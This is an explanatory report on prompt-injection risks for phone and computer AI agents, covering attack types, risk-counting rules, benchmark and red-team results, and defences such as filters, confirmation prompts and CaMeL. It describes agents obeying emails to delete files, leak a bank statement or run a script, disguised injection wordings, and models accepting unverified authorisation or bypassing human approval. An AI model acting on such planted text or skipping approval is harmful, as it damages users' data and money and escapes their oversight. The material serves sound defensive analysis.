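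The results also depend on how hard the attacker tries. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and a smaller open-source one. Ready-made malicious text worked on the Gemini agents in about 11 percent of cases. When an automated system rewrote the text up to 15 times, using the agent's reactions as a guide, their success rates rose to 78 and 82 percent. As with the Comet invitation, an attacker could do this rewriting in advance. The planted content was drawn over apps in an emulator, but it simulated things that an outsider could really send or post.

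Chen's and Jin's teams connected Google's models to their own test software. They did not test the Gemini assistant on Android, which has further protections.

### Which attacks a proper interface could stop

A proper system interface would let an approved assistant see the screen and operate apps without a debugging connection. It could stop some of these attacks completely, but others only if its designers planned for them.

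| Attack | What the attacker needs | Would a proper interface stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altering saved screenshots | Malicious app with storage permission | Yes, if the system passes the image directly to the agent |
| Intercepting broadcast typing | Malicious app, no permissions | Yes, if typing goes only to the intended app |
| Running commands on the computer | A way to show the agent text, in these tests through a malicious app | Yes, if the agent no longer needs a computer |
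| Redirecting a tap | Malicious app, sometimes with permission to post notifications | Only if the system checks that the same app is still in front |
| Showing a false login screen | Malicious app with accessibility access | Only if the system reliably tells the agent which app it is looking at |
| Adding faint or hidden text | Malicious app, with permission to draw over others for faint text | Partly, by leaving out what the user cannot see |
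| Planting instructions in emails, posts, invitations or web pages | The ability to send or publish something | No |

The first three attacks exploit agents' makeshift access to the phone, so in principle they could disappear without any improvement in the model's judgement. Developers could also prevent them now, since MobA already avoids saving screenshots and Open-AutoGLM handles commands safely. Not all of these faults, therefore, are due to Google's failure to provide an interface.

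Redirected taps are harder to classify. Qian and colleagues argue that the delay between looking and acting exists however an agent reads the screen or sends its taps, so an official interface that only replaced the debugging connection would not fix the problem. But the operating system tracks which app is in front, and it could cancel a tap if that app had changed. An interface that let an agent call a named function, such as "create note", would avoid the problem because the agent would not have to tap a position on the screen.

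The last attack in the table comes from reading untrusted content. An interface can deliver an email more reliably, but it will still deliver whatever the sender wrote. The attack does not require the agent to look at a screen. Chen and colleagues also planted instructions in data that agents received directly from external tools, and treated this as a version of the same attack.

### What each side can argue from this

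Google and Apple can fairly say that independent agents add dangers. Gemini does not need a debugging connection or a computer that accepts commands from a model. A user who sets up one of these open-source agents weakens protections that limit what a malicious app can do. This partly answers Tsai's argument that ordinary apps already have much of the same access, because a malicious app can trick an agent that operates other apps into using permissions the malicious app lacks.

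The platform owners' better argument is that an official interface would leave some faults unfixed. It would bring screen-operating agents to many people who would never turn on debugging. If those agents still follow instructions in product reviews, they will have more reliable access to the phone but be just as easy to mislead.

Rivals can reply that they use makeshift access partly because they have been shut out. Zhang and colleagues write that agents should be able to check what is happening on a phone through system functions that a malicious app cannot fake. They add that such functions do not yet exist. Only the maker of the operating system can provide them. On this view, Android's official screen-automation feature, with its certification requirements, remedies some of the dangers that Google describes.

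They can also point to the attacks on Gemini, in which planted text arrived in invitations and notifications even though Gemini was using access that Google had designed.

The evidence helps Apple less than it helps Google. All of these tests used Android, and Zhang's team notes that iOS does not let apps draw over one another in the same way. Apple's dispute with the Commission is also about access that Apple would design, so faults in Android's debugging tools are weak evidence of how safe that access would be.

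If phone makers refuse access to outside assistants, the danger falls if people give up on those assistants, but it may rise if they turn to makeshift ones instead. Open-AutoGLM's instructions guide people through enabling debugging and installing the vulnerable keyboard, according to The Hacker News. The project has more than 25,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects that interest them. That suggests demand, at least among technically minded users, but people who star the project haven't necessarily connected the agent to the phone they use every day.

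## Does the danger grow with the permissions granted?

Năsulea and Năsulea, like Apple, argue that an assistant becomes more dangerous as it gains more access to a phone. This could mean that an attacker has more ways to attack, that attacks succeed more often, or that a successful attack does the victim more harm. These do not always increase together. For example, permission to make payments raises the possible loss but gives strangers no new way to reach the assistant.

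### Two rules about dangerous combinations

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An assistant without access to private data has nothing to leak. One that reads only its owner's words never receives the attacker's instructions, and one with no outside connection cannot send data to the attacker.

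The outside connection is hard to remove because even loading an image can leak data, as EchoLeak showed. A single tool can also provide all three abilities. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read strangers' public bug reports, open private code and publish what it found. Mailbox access also provides all three if the assistant can both read and send mail.

This condition applies only to theft. When Nassi's team made Gemini open the windows, no data had to leave the house. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a less noticeable example from a public hacking contest. A marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would miss the deadline even though no data had left the mailbox.

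Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these cases. It considers whether an agent can process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these abilities in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If it needs all three, a person should approve its actions, or the developer should find another reliable check.

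Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or limit what it sends to mail for trusted recipients or drafts the user has checked. An agent's abilities can also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

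Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without thinking and that approval works badly for agents that run in the background. The rule also depends on what a developer considers sensitive. If the developer does not count smart windows as sensitive, an agent that reads invitations and opens windows has only two of the properties and satisfies the rule.

Neither rule measures how much access an agent has. An assistant that can read and send email already meets all three of Willison's conditions and has all three of Meta's properties. Giving it access to payments, photos and the front door lock as well would not change the result under either rule, though it would matter to the owner.

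### Counting the paths

If an assistant reads *m* sources of untrusted text and can take *k* harmful actions, an attacker has up to *m* × *k* paths from a source to an action. Permission to read one more source adds up to *k* paths, and permission to take one more harmful action adds up to *m*.

Suppose a phone assistant reads emails, calendar invitations, notifications, web pages and shared documents. It can send an email, share a photo, buy something, delete a file, move a meeting and add a note. An instruction hidden in any of the five sources might trigger any of the six actions, which makes up to 5 × 6 = 30 attack paths. If the owner stops the assistant from reading notifications, 4 × 6 = 24 remain. If the owner instead stops it from both reading and sending email, 4 × 5 = 20 remain.

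A rival assistant that replaces Siri and gets the same access has the same number of attack paths. Someone who keeps both assistants running has up to twice as many, because a malicious invitation could hijack either one.

Theft also requires something to steal, so the maximum number of theft paths is the number of sources times the number of private data stores times the number of ways to send data out. An agent with five sources, four stores and two ways out has up to 40 theft paths. If any of the three numbers is zero, there are no theft paths, which matches Willison's condition.

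*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves one version of the claim that danger grows with access. It considers agents that delegate work to other agents, each with no more access than the one before. An attacker who takes over an agent further down the chain can never reach more than an attacker who takes over one higher up. This follows directly, because the lower agent's permissions are all included in the higher agent's. The proof does not show how much danger an extra permission adds, and the path count is only a rough guide to that.

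According to *PRISM* (2026), two set-ups with the same number of permissions can differ greatly in security, because an attacker will pick the most useful way in. Permissions also combine, so a count that lists "read email" as harmless would miss the risk that email gives access to other accounts. *PRISM* links two tools when one produces a credential that the other can use. Zenity exploited such a link when it read login messages in a hijacked Gmail account and used them to take over the owner's accounts elsewhere.

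### What happens when researchers take tools away

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, varied which tools an agent could see and recorded how often an attacker got the action they wanted. Their simulated office had 100 tools for email, calendars and files. They wrote 80 tasks in which a risky tool looked useful before anyone had authorised it. They then planted malicious instructions in the emails and files, using three wordings for each task. The agent in the main test was a simple program, rather than a language model, that obeyed a planted instruction whenever it could see the tool the instruction called for.

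| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step, on average | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those usable at that moment | 1.51 | 75% |
| Those needed next for the task | 0.20 | 25% |
| Those needed next, with risky ones hidden until authorised | 0.18 | 0% |

The program could still do all its normal tasks in every set-up. Choosing tools by keyword removed about 90% of the risky ones but stopped no attacks, presumably because a request about email brings up the email tools that the attacker wants. The last two set-ups showed the program almost the same number of risky tools, yet a quarter of the attacks succeeded in one and none in the other, so which tools were removed mattered far more than how many.

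These percentages do not predict how often a real assistant would fail, because the program had no judgement. Iyer and Babu also tried the last two set-ups with seven real language models and got the same 25 and 0 percent for every one. Such identical results are a little suspicious. The software forced models to choose a tool where it could, and it probably offered very few, so the models may have called the risky tool because they had no alternative.

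Hiding a tool from the agent also stops helping when the user's task requires that tool. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the rent payment. An instruction planted in the notice tells the agent to redirect a different regular payment to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so removing it would prevent the theft but also stop the agent from raising the rent payment. A safer permission would cover only the rent payment and its new amount. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly tells businesses that a valid credential may give access to a system but does not establish which actions someone has authorised.

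Comparisons of existing agents support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) reports 150 attempts to hijack each of four agents that analyse databases. Three of them let some attacks reach the computer they ran on. No attack reached the computer through the fourth, DB-GPT, which ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can touch. The four products differ in other ways too, but sandboxes are designed to contain damage. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), a list of approved destinations for outgoing data reliably stopped leaks however the attacker worded the instruction. An everyday example is Gemini on the iPhone, where its narrower access ruled out the notification attack.

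*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took 456 attacks that had worked on an agent with only a command line and replayed them on Claude Code and Codex, which offer more specialised tools. Only 22 percent worked again. The specialised tools may not explain the drop, because both products can also run commands, and some of the attacks would probably have failed on a second attempt anyway.

No published experiment appears to have given one commercial phone assistant increasing permissions and measured the damage at each step. The existing evidence shows that withholding permission for an action prevents it, even when the model is easily manipulated, but doesn't show how the danger changes as permissions are added.

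### More sources mean more attempts

If each hostile text has probability *p* of hijacking an assistant, and the attempts are independent, an assistant that reads *n* of them resists them all with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant reads 20 hostile emails a year and each has a 0.5 percent chance of hijacking it. The chance of at least one hijacking that year is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5 percent. If the owner also lets it read notifications, and these bring another 20 hostile texts, the chance rises to about 18 percent. Permission to take a new action, such as buying things, would not change the number of hostile texts but would let a successful attacker do more.

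The contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran partly supports the assumption of independence. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. For each model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, as they would if *p* stayed about the same. However, success depended heavily on the text. Only 0.5 percent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, but when the organisers reran attacks that had already succeeded against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

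This can make the danger lower or higher than calculated. If a particular text always fails against an assistant, sending it 20 times achieves no more than sending it once, and the formula overstates the danger. But an attacker who has found a working text in advance, as Zenity did with its Comet invitation, has a *p* of perhaps 50 percent instead of 0.5 percent. If two such messages were independent, at least one would succeed in about three cases out of four.

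Attacks on different people are not independent either. One template in the contest, based on the claim that the model was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. For a million owners like the one in the illustration, the formula gives about 95,000 hijackings a year. The real number could be close to zero in most years and very large in a year when someone finds a text that works on a popular assistant.

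The contest's success rates can't replace the invented 0.5 percent, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a stranger sending an email usually has to guess. Nobody knows how many hostile texts a typical phone owner receives, so the formula is more useful for comparing permissions than for predicting anyone's risk.

### The size of the loss

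A one-in-a-hundred chance of an attack is a nuisance if the attacker can only add a silly note to a phone, but a good reason not to connect a bank account that the attacker could empty. Sharma and colleagues account for this difference by weighting unnecessary actions according to whether the user can undo them and whom they affect. A reversible action that affects only the user, such as reading a file or writing a draft, has a weight of 1. The weight is 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action that involves other people or money.

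On this scale, sending an email, sharing a photo and buying something would each weigh 27 in the phone example. Deleting a file for good would weigh 9, moving a meeting 3 and adding a note 1. The weights add up to 94, or 470 across the five sources.

| Access the owner removes | Paths left | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 470 |
| Adding notes | 25 | 465 |
| Reading notifications | 24 | 376 |
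| Buying things | 25 | 335 |
| Reading and sending email | 20 | 268 |

Removing notes and removing purchases each eliminate five paths, but removing notes reduces the weighted total by only 1 percent, while removing purchases reduces it by 29 percent. The weights are chosen rather than measured, and they don't account for amounts, so a stolen holiday photo counts as much as a stolen passport scan. They still rank the options more sensibly than a plain count does.

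### OpenClaw and the command line

OpenClaw has nearly every kind of access in these examples. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) notes that OpenClaw has all three of Meta's properties by design. It takes in text from several messaging channels and the web, and can reach files, the command line and websites where the user is logged in.

According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), OpenClaw typically runs with the same privileges as its user, and its main session has no sandbox by default. It can also access its own program files, so a malicious email could in theory make it switch off its security features. On a computer that lets the user make system-wide changes without typing a password, a hijacked session could change user passwords and keep control of the machine.

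The bank statement was the first part of Android Authority's test in February 2026. The journalist then sent an email asking the agent to delete the whole documents folder, supposedly to hide a birthday surprise from the journalist's wife, and the agent deleted it. A third email asked the agent to download and run a script to fix an unspecified "IT problem". The agent ran the script, which filled the computer with random folders and documents.

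The path count here was one source and three harmful actions. Only the bank statement fits Willison's condition, since deleting a folder sends nothing out. The script was the most dangerous of the three because it could have contained anything, including a program that gave the attacker lasting remote access.

All three attacks went through the command line, which the agent used to fetch the mail, list the documents and send the bank statement. Nguyen and colleagues built their test agent the same way, with one tool that could read and edit files, install software and contact outside services. A settings screen might show command-line access as a single permission, but it includes most of the others. Anyone comparing two assistants should therefore look at what each can do rather than how many permissions its owner granted.

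The test does not show how much the danger would have fallen with less access, because the journalist did not repeat it with fewer permissions. However, an agent that could read the mailbox and write summaries but had no command line could not have deleted the folder or run the script.

A wider survey suggests that access is a persistent problem for OpenClaw. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) covers 162 Reddit posts and 180 confirmed GitHub issues about its security. Most of the weaknesses they describe involve access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection or unsafe execution. These are concerns that people reported, so they don't show how many attacks took place. The paper recommends that developers grant permissions at the moment of each action instead of once at the start.

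### Full Disk Access on the Mac

Apple has since responded to a similar worry. On 2 October 2026 it announced on its developer blog that Mac users would have to take more explicit action before giving an app Full Disk Access, as Voorhees reported in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls* (2026). Apple gave no date for the change and did not explain how the new controls would work, according to Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026).

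*AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (Shivam, 2026) describes Full Disk Access, an existing permission that lets an app open all files on the computer, including data from Mail, Messages and Safari, backups and some administrative settings. A narrower setting gives an app access only to particular locations, such as the Desktop or Documents folder. Apps cannot grant themselves Full Disk Access, so the user already has to turn it on in System Settings.

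Apple created this permission for programs such as backup software, which has to copy everything. Backup software only copies a malicious email, whereas an agent may follow the email's instructions, so the permission is more dangerous when an agent has it. It also adds to two parts of the path count, because Mail and Messages contain both private data and text from strangers.

Desktop versions of agents such as OpenClaw, Dots and Muse often encourage users to grant Full Disk Access, according to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*. Days before Apple's announcement, a technology columnist complained that Muse had read private messages after the columnist had refused permission, as far as they knew. Meta replied that Muse can do this only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector. Apple did not mention Muse, but wrote that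 some developers were exposing people's data without those people fully understanding this.

The planned change may reduce the number of people who say yes without realising what they are granting, but it will not make an agent any safer for someone who still says yes.

Apple predicted that the risks of this access "will grow substantially" as agents become more capable and autonomous. This goes beyond the claim that more permissions mean more danger, because it implies that the same permission becomes riskier when given to a better agent. There is a serious objection to that implication.

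### Would a stronger model cancel out the risk?

Stronger models may be harder to fool, so a capable assistant with broad access could be safer than a weak one with less. Android Authority's test gives this some support. Two small Gemini models refused to delete the documents or run the script without confirmation, while the older Qwen3 did both. But the Gemini models did search for the financial documents, and the journalist hit a usage limit before finding out whether they would send them.

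Larger tests have found no reliable link between a model's ability and its resistance to attack. In the contest, attacks succeeded slightly less often against models that scored higher on a test of difficult science questions, but Dziemian and colleagues note that with only 13 models this could easily have been chance. Nguyen and colleagues found that attackers hijacked GPT-5 about three times as often as the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often mistook a planted instruction for a necessary step in the job and carried it out along with the user's request.

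Training against prompt injection seems to matter more than general capability. In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), before this training, attacks succeeded most often against the most capable of three Llama models on every test. The training lowered the success rate for all three. Some stronger models released since these tests may resist better. That would undermine Apple's prediction about capability, but not about autonomy, because an agent that works longer without supervision gives its owner fewer chances to notice a problem.

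Broader access can outweigh even a large improvement in resistance to attacks. The expected loss is the chance of a hijacking multiplied by the damage it would do. If attacks succeed a tenth as often against a new model, but its owner responds by giving it enough access to make a hijacking twenty times as damaging, the expected loss doubles. People tend to give more access to an assistant that works well, and companies design more capable assistants to need more access.

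A more capable model may be less likely to obey a malicious email but better at carrying out the attacker's instructions when it does. Android Authority's journalist thought that a more powerful model than Qwen3 would have even less trouble searching deeper folders.

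## How well do present defences hold?

Some defences make planted text less likely to hijack an assistant, and others limit what a hijacked assistant can do. Companies usually combine the two, so a low attack success rate in a test can come from a model that ignores the planted instruction, a filter that catches it or a rule that blocks the resulting action.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

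To make Gemini resist prompt injection, Google trains it on realistic injections aimed at sensitive information, which an automated attacker writes (Google DeepMind, 2025). The training teaches Gemini to ignore the planted instruction and do what the user asked. OpenAI tests its models with a similar attacker it built, GPT-Red.

The best comparison between companies uses attacks that Gray Swan, a security company, collects from public contests like the one Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Gray Swan keeps the attacks that worked on many models. By September 2026 it had 1,804 of them in 37 scenarios, in which attackers try to steal private data, destroy files or make payments. Anthropic published results in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5.1. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1 percent of cases with one attempt and 1.0 percent with 15. For Claude Opus 5, the figure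 after 15 attempts was 4.8 percent. The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2 percent, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent.

Anthropic has an interest in publishing this comparison, but the method did not favour its models. Gray Swan tested them without Anthropic's special safeguards against injection, while the other companies' public services may have had theirs switched on.

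OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, the predecessor of its GPT-6 models, found average success rates of 2.94 to 3.77 percent for indirect injection, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Direct attacks by GPT-Red worked about 0.05 percent of the time. On an earlier version of Gray Swan's test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0 percent of cases and against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5 percent, according to a chart discussed in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI's figures are not comparable with Gray Swan's because they come from different scenarios.

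On that earlier version, Opus 5 scored 2.0 percent after 15 attempts, less than half its September figure. Anthropic later added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results. It also started including cases in which a safety filter hands the request to an older model, so newer attacks may not explain the whole difference. These percentages measure a model's resistance only to the attacks tested, and attackers keep writing new ones.

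Newer models have mostly kept or extended these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against attackers who could adapt, although it did worse than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's collection.

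Haiku's remaining weakness was mostly in operating graphical interfaces, as was Fable 5.1's. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1 percent of cases when it used a graphical interface, 0.3 percent when it wrote code and none when it called tools directly. These results give phone makers some support for saying that their own assistants are safer than rivals that depend on screen automation, but they also give those rivals a reason to ask for access to the functions that Gemini and Siri can call.

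### Why one attempt and many attempts give different numbers

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in November 2025 a single strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 100.

If every attempt independently had a 4.7 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts, 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*n*, would be 38 percent after ten attempts and more than 99 percent after 100. The real figure after 100 attempts is far lower because some situations are much harder to attack than others. If each attempt had an 8 percent chance in 60 percent of situations and no chance in the other 40 percent, the success rate would be 4.8 percent after one attempt, 34 percent after ten and 60 percent after 100, which is close to what Gray Swan found.

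The one-attempt figure therefore measures how often an average attack works, while the figure after many attempts comes closer to measuring how many situations an attacker can succeed in at all. An attacker who sends a single untested email to a stranger can expect the lower success rate, but one who practises first, as Zenity did with Comet, can expect something closer to the higher one.

Anthropic says that tests with many attempts are designed to favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That is a good argument for a company's private coding agent but a weaker one for a phone assistant. Anyone can buy the same phone and practise without the victim or the victim's employer noticing, although the maker might spot suspicious activity on its servers. The attacker would still have to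 guess what is in the victim's mailbox, but Anthropic's system card notes that an attacker doesn't need a particular victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Gray Swan's collection is fixed, so it cannot show what happens when an attacker studies a defence and designs an attack to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed such attacks against 12 published defences. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team raised the rate above 90 percent for most of the 12.

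In one of their methods, a language model proposed variations on an attack, software scored each one, and the best became the starting point for the next round. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On the scenarios where they compared the two, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time.

Two of the defences rely on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. As few as 1 percent of attacks succeeded in a standard test with fixed attacks, but more than 95 percent succeeded with the automated search. A typical successful attack presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating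 the user's request didn't help.

Anthropic advises developers to put pasted emails between tags that contain a random identifier, but says this is only one layer of protection because tags are plain text and can be copied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*.

Training did no better in the same study. *Meta-SecAlign* had reported that, after its training method made three Llama models more resistant, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time on AgentDojo, a public test of agents doing everyday tasks. Against the automated search, the rate was 96 percent. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. There, only training that kept generating new attacks against the model gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack it used.

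SecurityWeek describes a test from Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) in which an automated attacker kept promising wordings and discarded the others. In an email scenario, the attacker succeeded 99.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5.

Anthropic cites Nasr's paper as a reason not to rely on fixed tests, and now also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and Gray Swan trains it on those scenarios. In September 2026 Anthropic reported results for a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. In the table, "probes" are Anthropic's filters for incoming text.

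| Model, with reasoning on | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes | Scenarios broken despite probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked very safe in tests where the attacker's success rate was under 3 percent. A better attacker raised that rate to over 90 percent in the same scenarios with the same number of attempts. Readers therefore need to know how good the attacker was to interpret a low rate in a system card.

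In the test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 involved a request that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had answered. Anthropic runs a separate classifier to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, and when it flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened with about 64 percent of the requests in that test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. The newer model may be that resistant, but the classifier may also have diverted the most aggressive attacks away from it. For the user, it makes no difference which model was hijacked. The safeguard against hacking had weakened the protection against prompt injection, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

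Coding agents run commands and read a lot of unfamiliar text, so these figures are a poor guide to how a phone assistant would fare. In 14 scenarios where Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its graphical interface, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts. The low rate may partly reflect a weaker attacker, since Gray Swan built a stronger one for the coding tests. Defences for this kind of use still seem to be improving quickly. Earlier in 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers working through a graphical interface succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 17.8 percent of cases on the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. With safeguards, they still succeeded in 57.1 percent of cases by the 200th attempt.

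### Filters

A filter is a separate model or program that checks text going into or out of the main model. Anthropic's probes inspect the result of each tool call before the main model acts on it. Google lists similar classifiers among Gemini's defences. Google says it also reminds Gemini to stick to the user's task and removes suspicious web addresses from its answers. A company can add or update a filter without retraining the main model.

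Two Meta filters together cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6 to 1.75 percent, according to VentureBeat. One, PromptGuard 2, looks for injected instructions, and the other checks whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. But AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed. When Nasr's team let its automated search adapt to PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and a filter from the company Protect AI, it got past each of them more than 90 percent of the time. It got past a fourth filter, PIGuard, 71 percent of the time.

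Successful injections can be hard to filter because they may contain nothing suspicious. One attack got past a filter with a note saying that company policy required every rescheduled meeting to be logged by deleting a temporary tracking file. Many real office emails look like this. A filter strict enough to stop the note would also block many legitimate messages, and the filters in the study already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

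Nasr's automated search had an advantage over most real attackers, because the researchers gave it each filter's verdict and confidence score. But the human contestants, who got only limited feedback, found hundreds of attacks that got past the filters. The researchers still recommend filters, because filters are easy to install and stop careless attackers.

Since then, Anthropic has combined two filters in what it calls auto mode. Probes check incoming text, and a classifier checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any that look dangerous. In a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64 percent of the time without safeguards and never with auto mode on. An earlier test of Opus 5 with 129 scenarios also ended with a success rate of zero, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt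 injection*.

That is a good result against skilled attackers, but it does not justify the headline. Professional testers developed the attacks used in the Fable 5.1 test against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on the newer ones. Nobody adapted them to auto mode. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr's team broke had also started out with attack success rates near zero. Even for these particular attacks, no successes in 110 scenarios is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 3 percent of similar situations.

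Anthropic argues that an attacker has to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed one attack in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get through. The Shade results give reason to doubt that assumption. Probes stopped about four fifths of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 5, but only about a fifth of those that would have worked on Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was the hardest of the three models to fool, so the attacks that succeeded against it were probably subtler, and subtle attacks may also fool a filter. Auto mode also has the action classifier, which was not part of that test, and an unusual action may be easier to spot than a well-disguised sentence.

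### Asking the user

The confirmation prompts in Gemini and Siri AI give the user a chance to stop an attack that has already misled the model.

There seems to be no published study of how often owners of AI assistants notice a malicious request among ordinary ones. In most of the demonstrations, the user was a researcher who already knew about the attack. The demonstrations show that an attacker can disguise a request, as Yair did with the question in Chinese, but not what share of users would fall for it.

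People will probably miss some malicious requests. In an invented example, an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day, and one request a year is malicious. The owner then has to answer 7,300 requests a year and should approve all but one. People who approve requests without reading them will almost never regret it. Asking less often would help them pay attention, but the software would then have to decide which actions need approval.

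Asking the user to confirm an action also works better against some attacks than others. In the meeting example, the user asked to move an appointment, so a question about emailing the budget draft to an unknown address should look strange. If the user had asked the assistant to send the draft to a colleague and an attacker had changed only the address, the same question would look normal, and the user would have to check the address to notice the attack. The note about logging rescheduled meetings would lead the assistant to ask about deleting a temporary file, which many people would approve without knowing what the file was.

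When Anthropic introduced Cowork, it told users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that Willison replied that it was not fair to ask this of "regular non-programmer users". A person who doesn't know how an agent normally works can hardly tell which of its actions are unusual.

If software outside the model asks the user to approve every payment, planted text cannot prevent the request. If the developer only instructs the model to ask, an attacker may persuade the model that the user has already agreed, as Zenity did with Atlas. Newer models have not clearly improved in this respect. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, was more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, and slightly more likely to bypass human approval.

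Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, so a classifier now makes many of these decisions. This spares users a stream of questions and avoids errors caused by fatigue. But an attacker can test wordings on a classifier thousands of times, which is impossible with a particular person.

### Keeping strangers' text away from the model that plans

Willison proposed a different approach in 2023, which later researchers call the Dual LLM pattern (an LLM is a large language model). One model plans the work and never reads untrusted text. Another reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues built on this in 2025 with CaMeL, which also records where each piece of data came from and checks rules before every action. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for extending CaMeL, describes the mechanism. In the meeting example it would work roughly like this:

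1. The planning model gets the user's request and the list of tools, but not the calendar entry. It writes a short program: find Thursday's budget meeting, get its length, find a free slot that long in the following week, and change the time.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the calendar entry and attaches labels that record its source (here, the sender of the invitation) and who may read it.
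3. Suppose the length appears only in the description. The interpreter passes the description to the reading model and asks for a number of minutes. The reading model also sees the order to forward the budget draft, but it has no tools with which to obey. Its answer goes into a variable in the program, and the planning model never reads it.
4. Before changing the calendar, the interpreter checks its rules for that action. They allow it, and the meeting moves.

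The program contains no step that searches files or sends email, so the draft stays where it is even if the planted text fools the reading model. The attacker can still spoil the user's schedule by making the reading model return a false number, such as eight hours for the length of the meeting.

In 2025, Gemini's orchestrator, which plans the assistant's actions, read calendar event titles in which Nassi's team had hidden instructions. CaMeL blocks this route because its planning model is never given untrusted text such as event titles.

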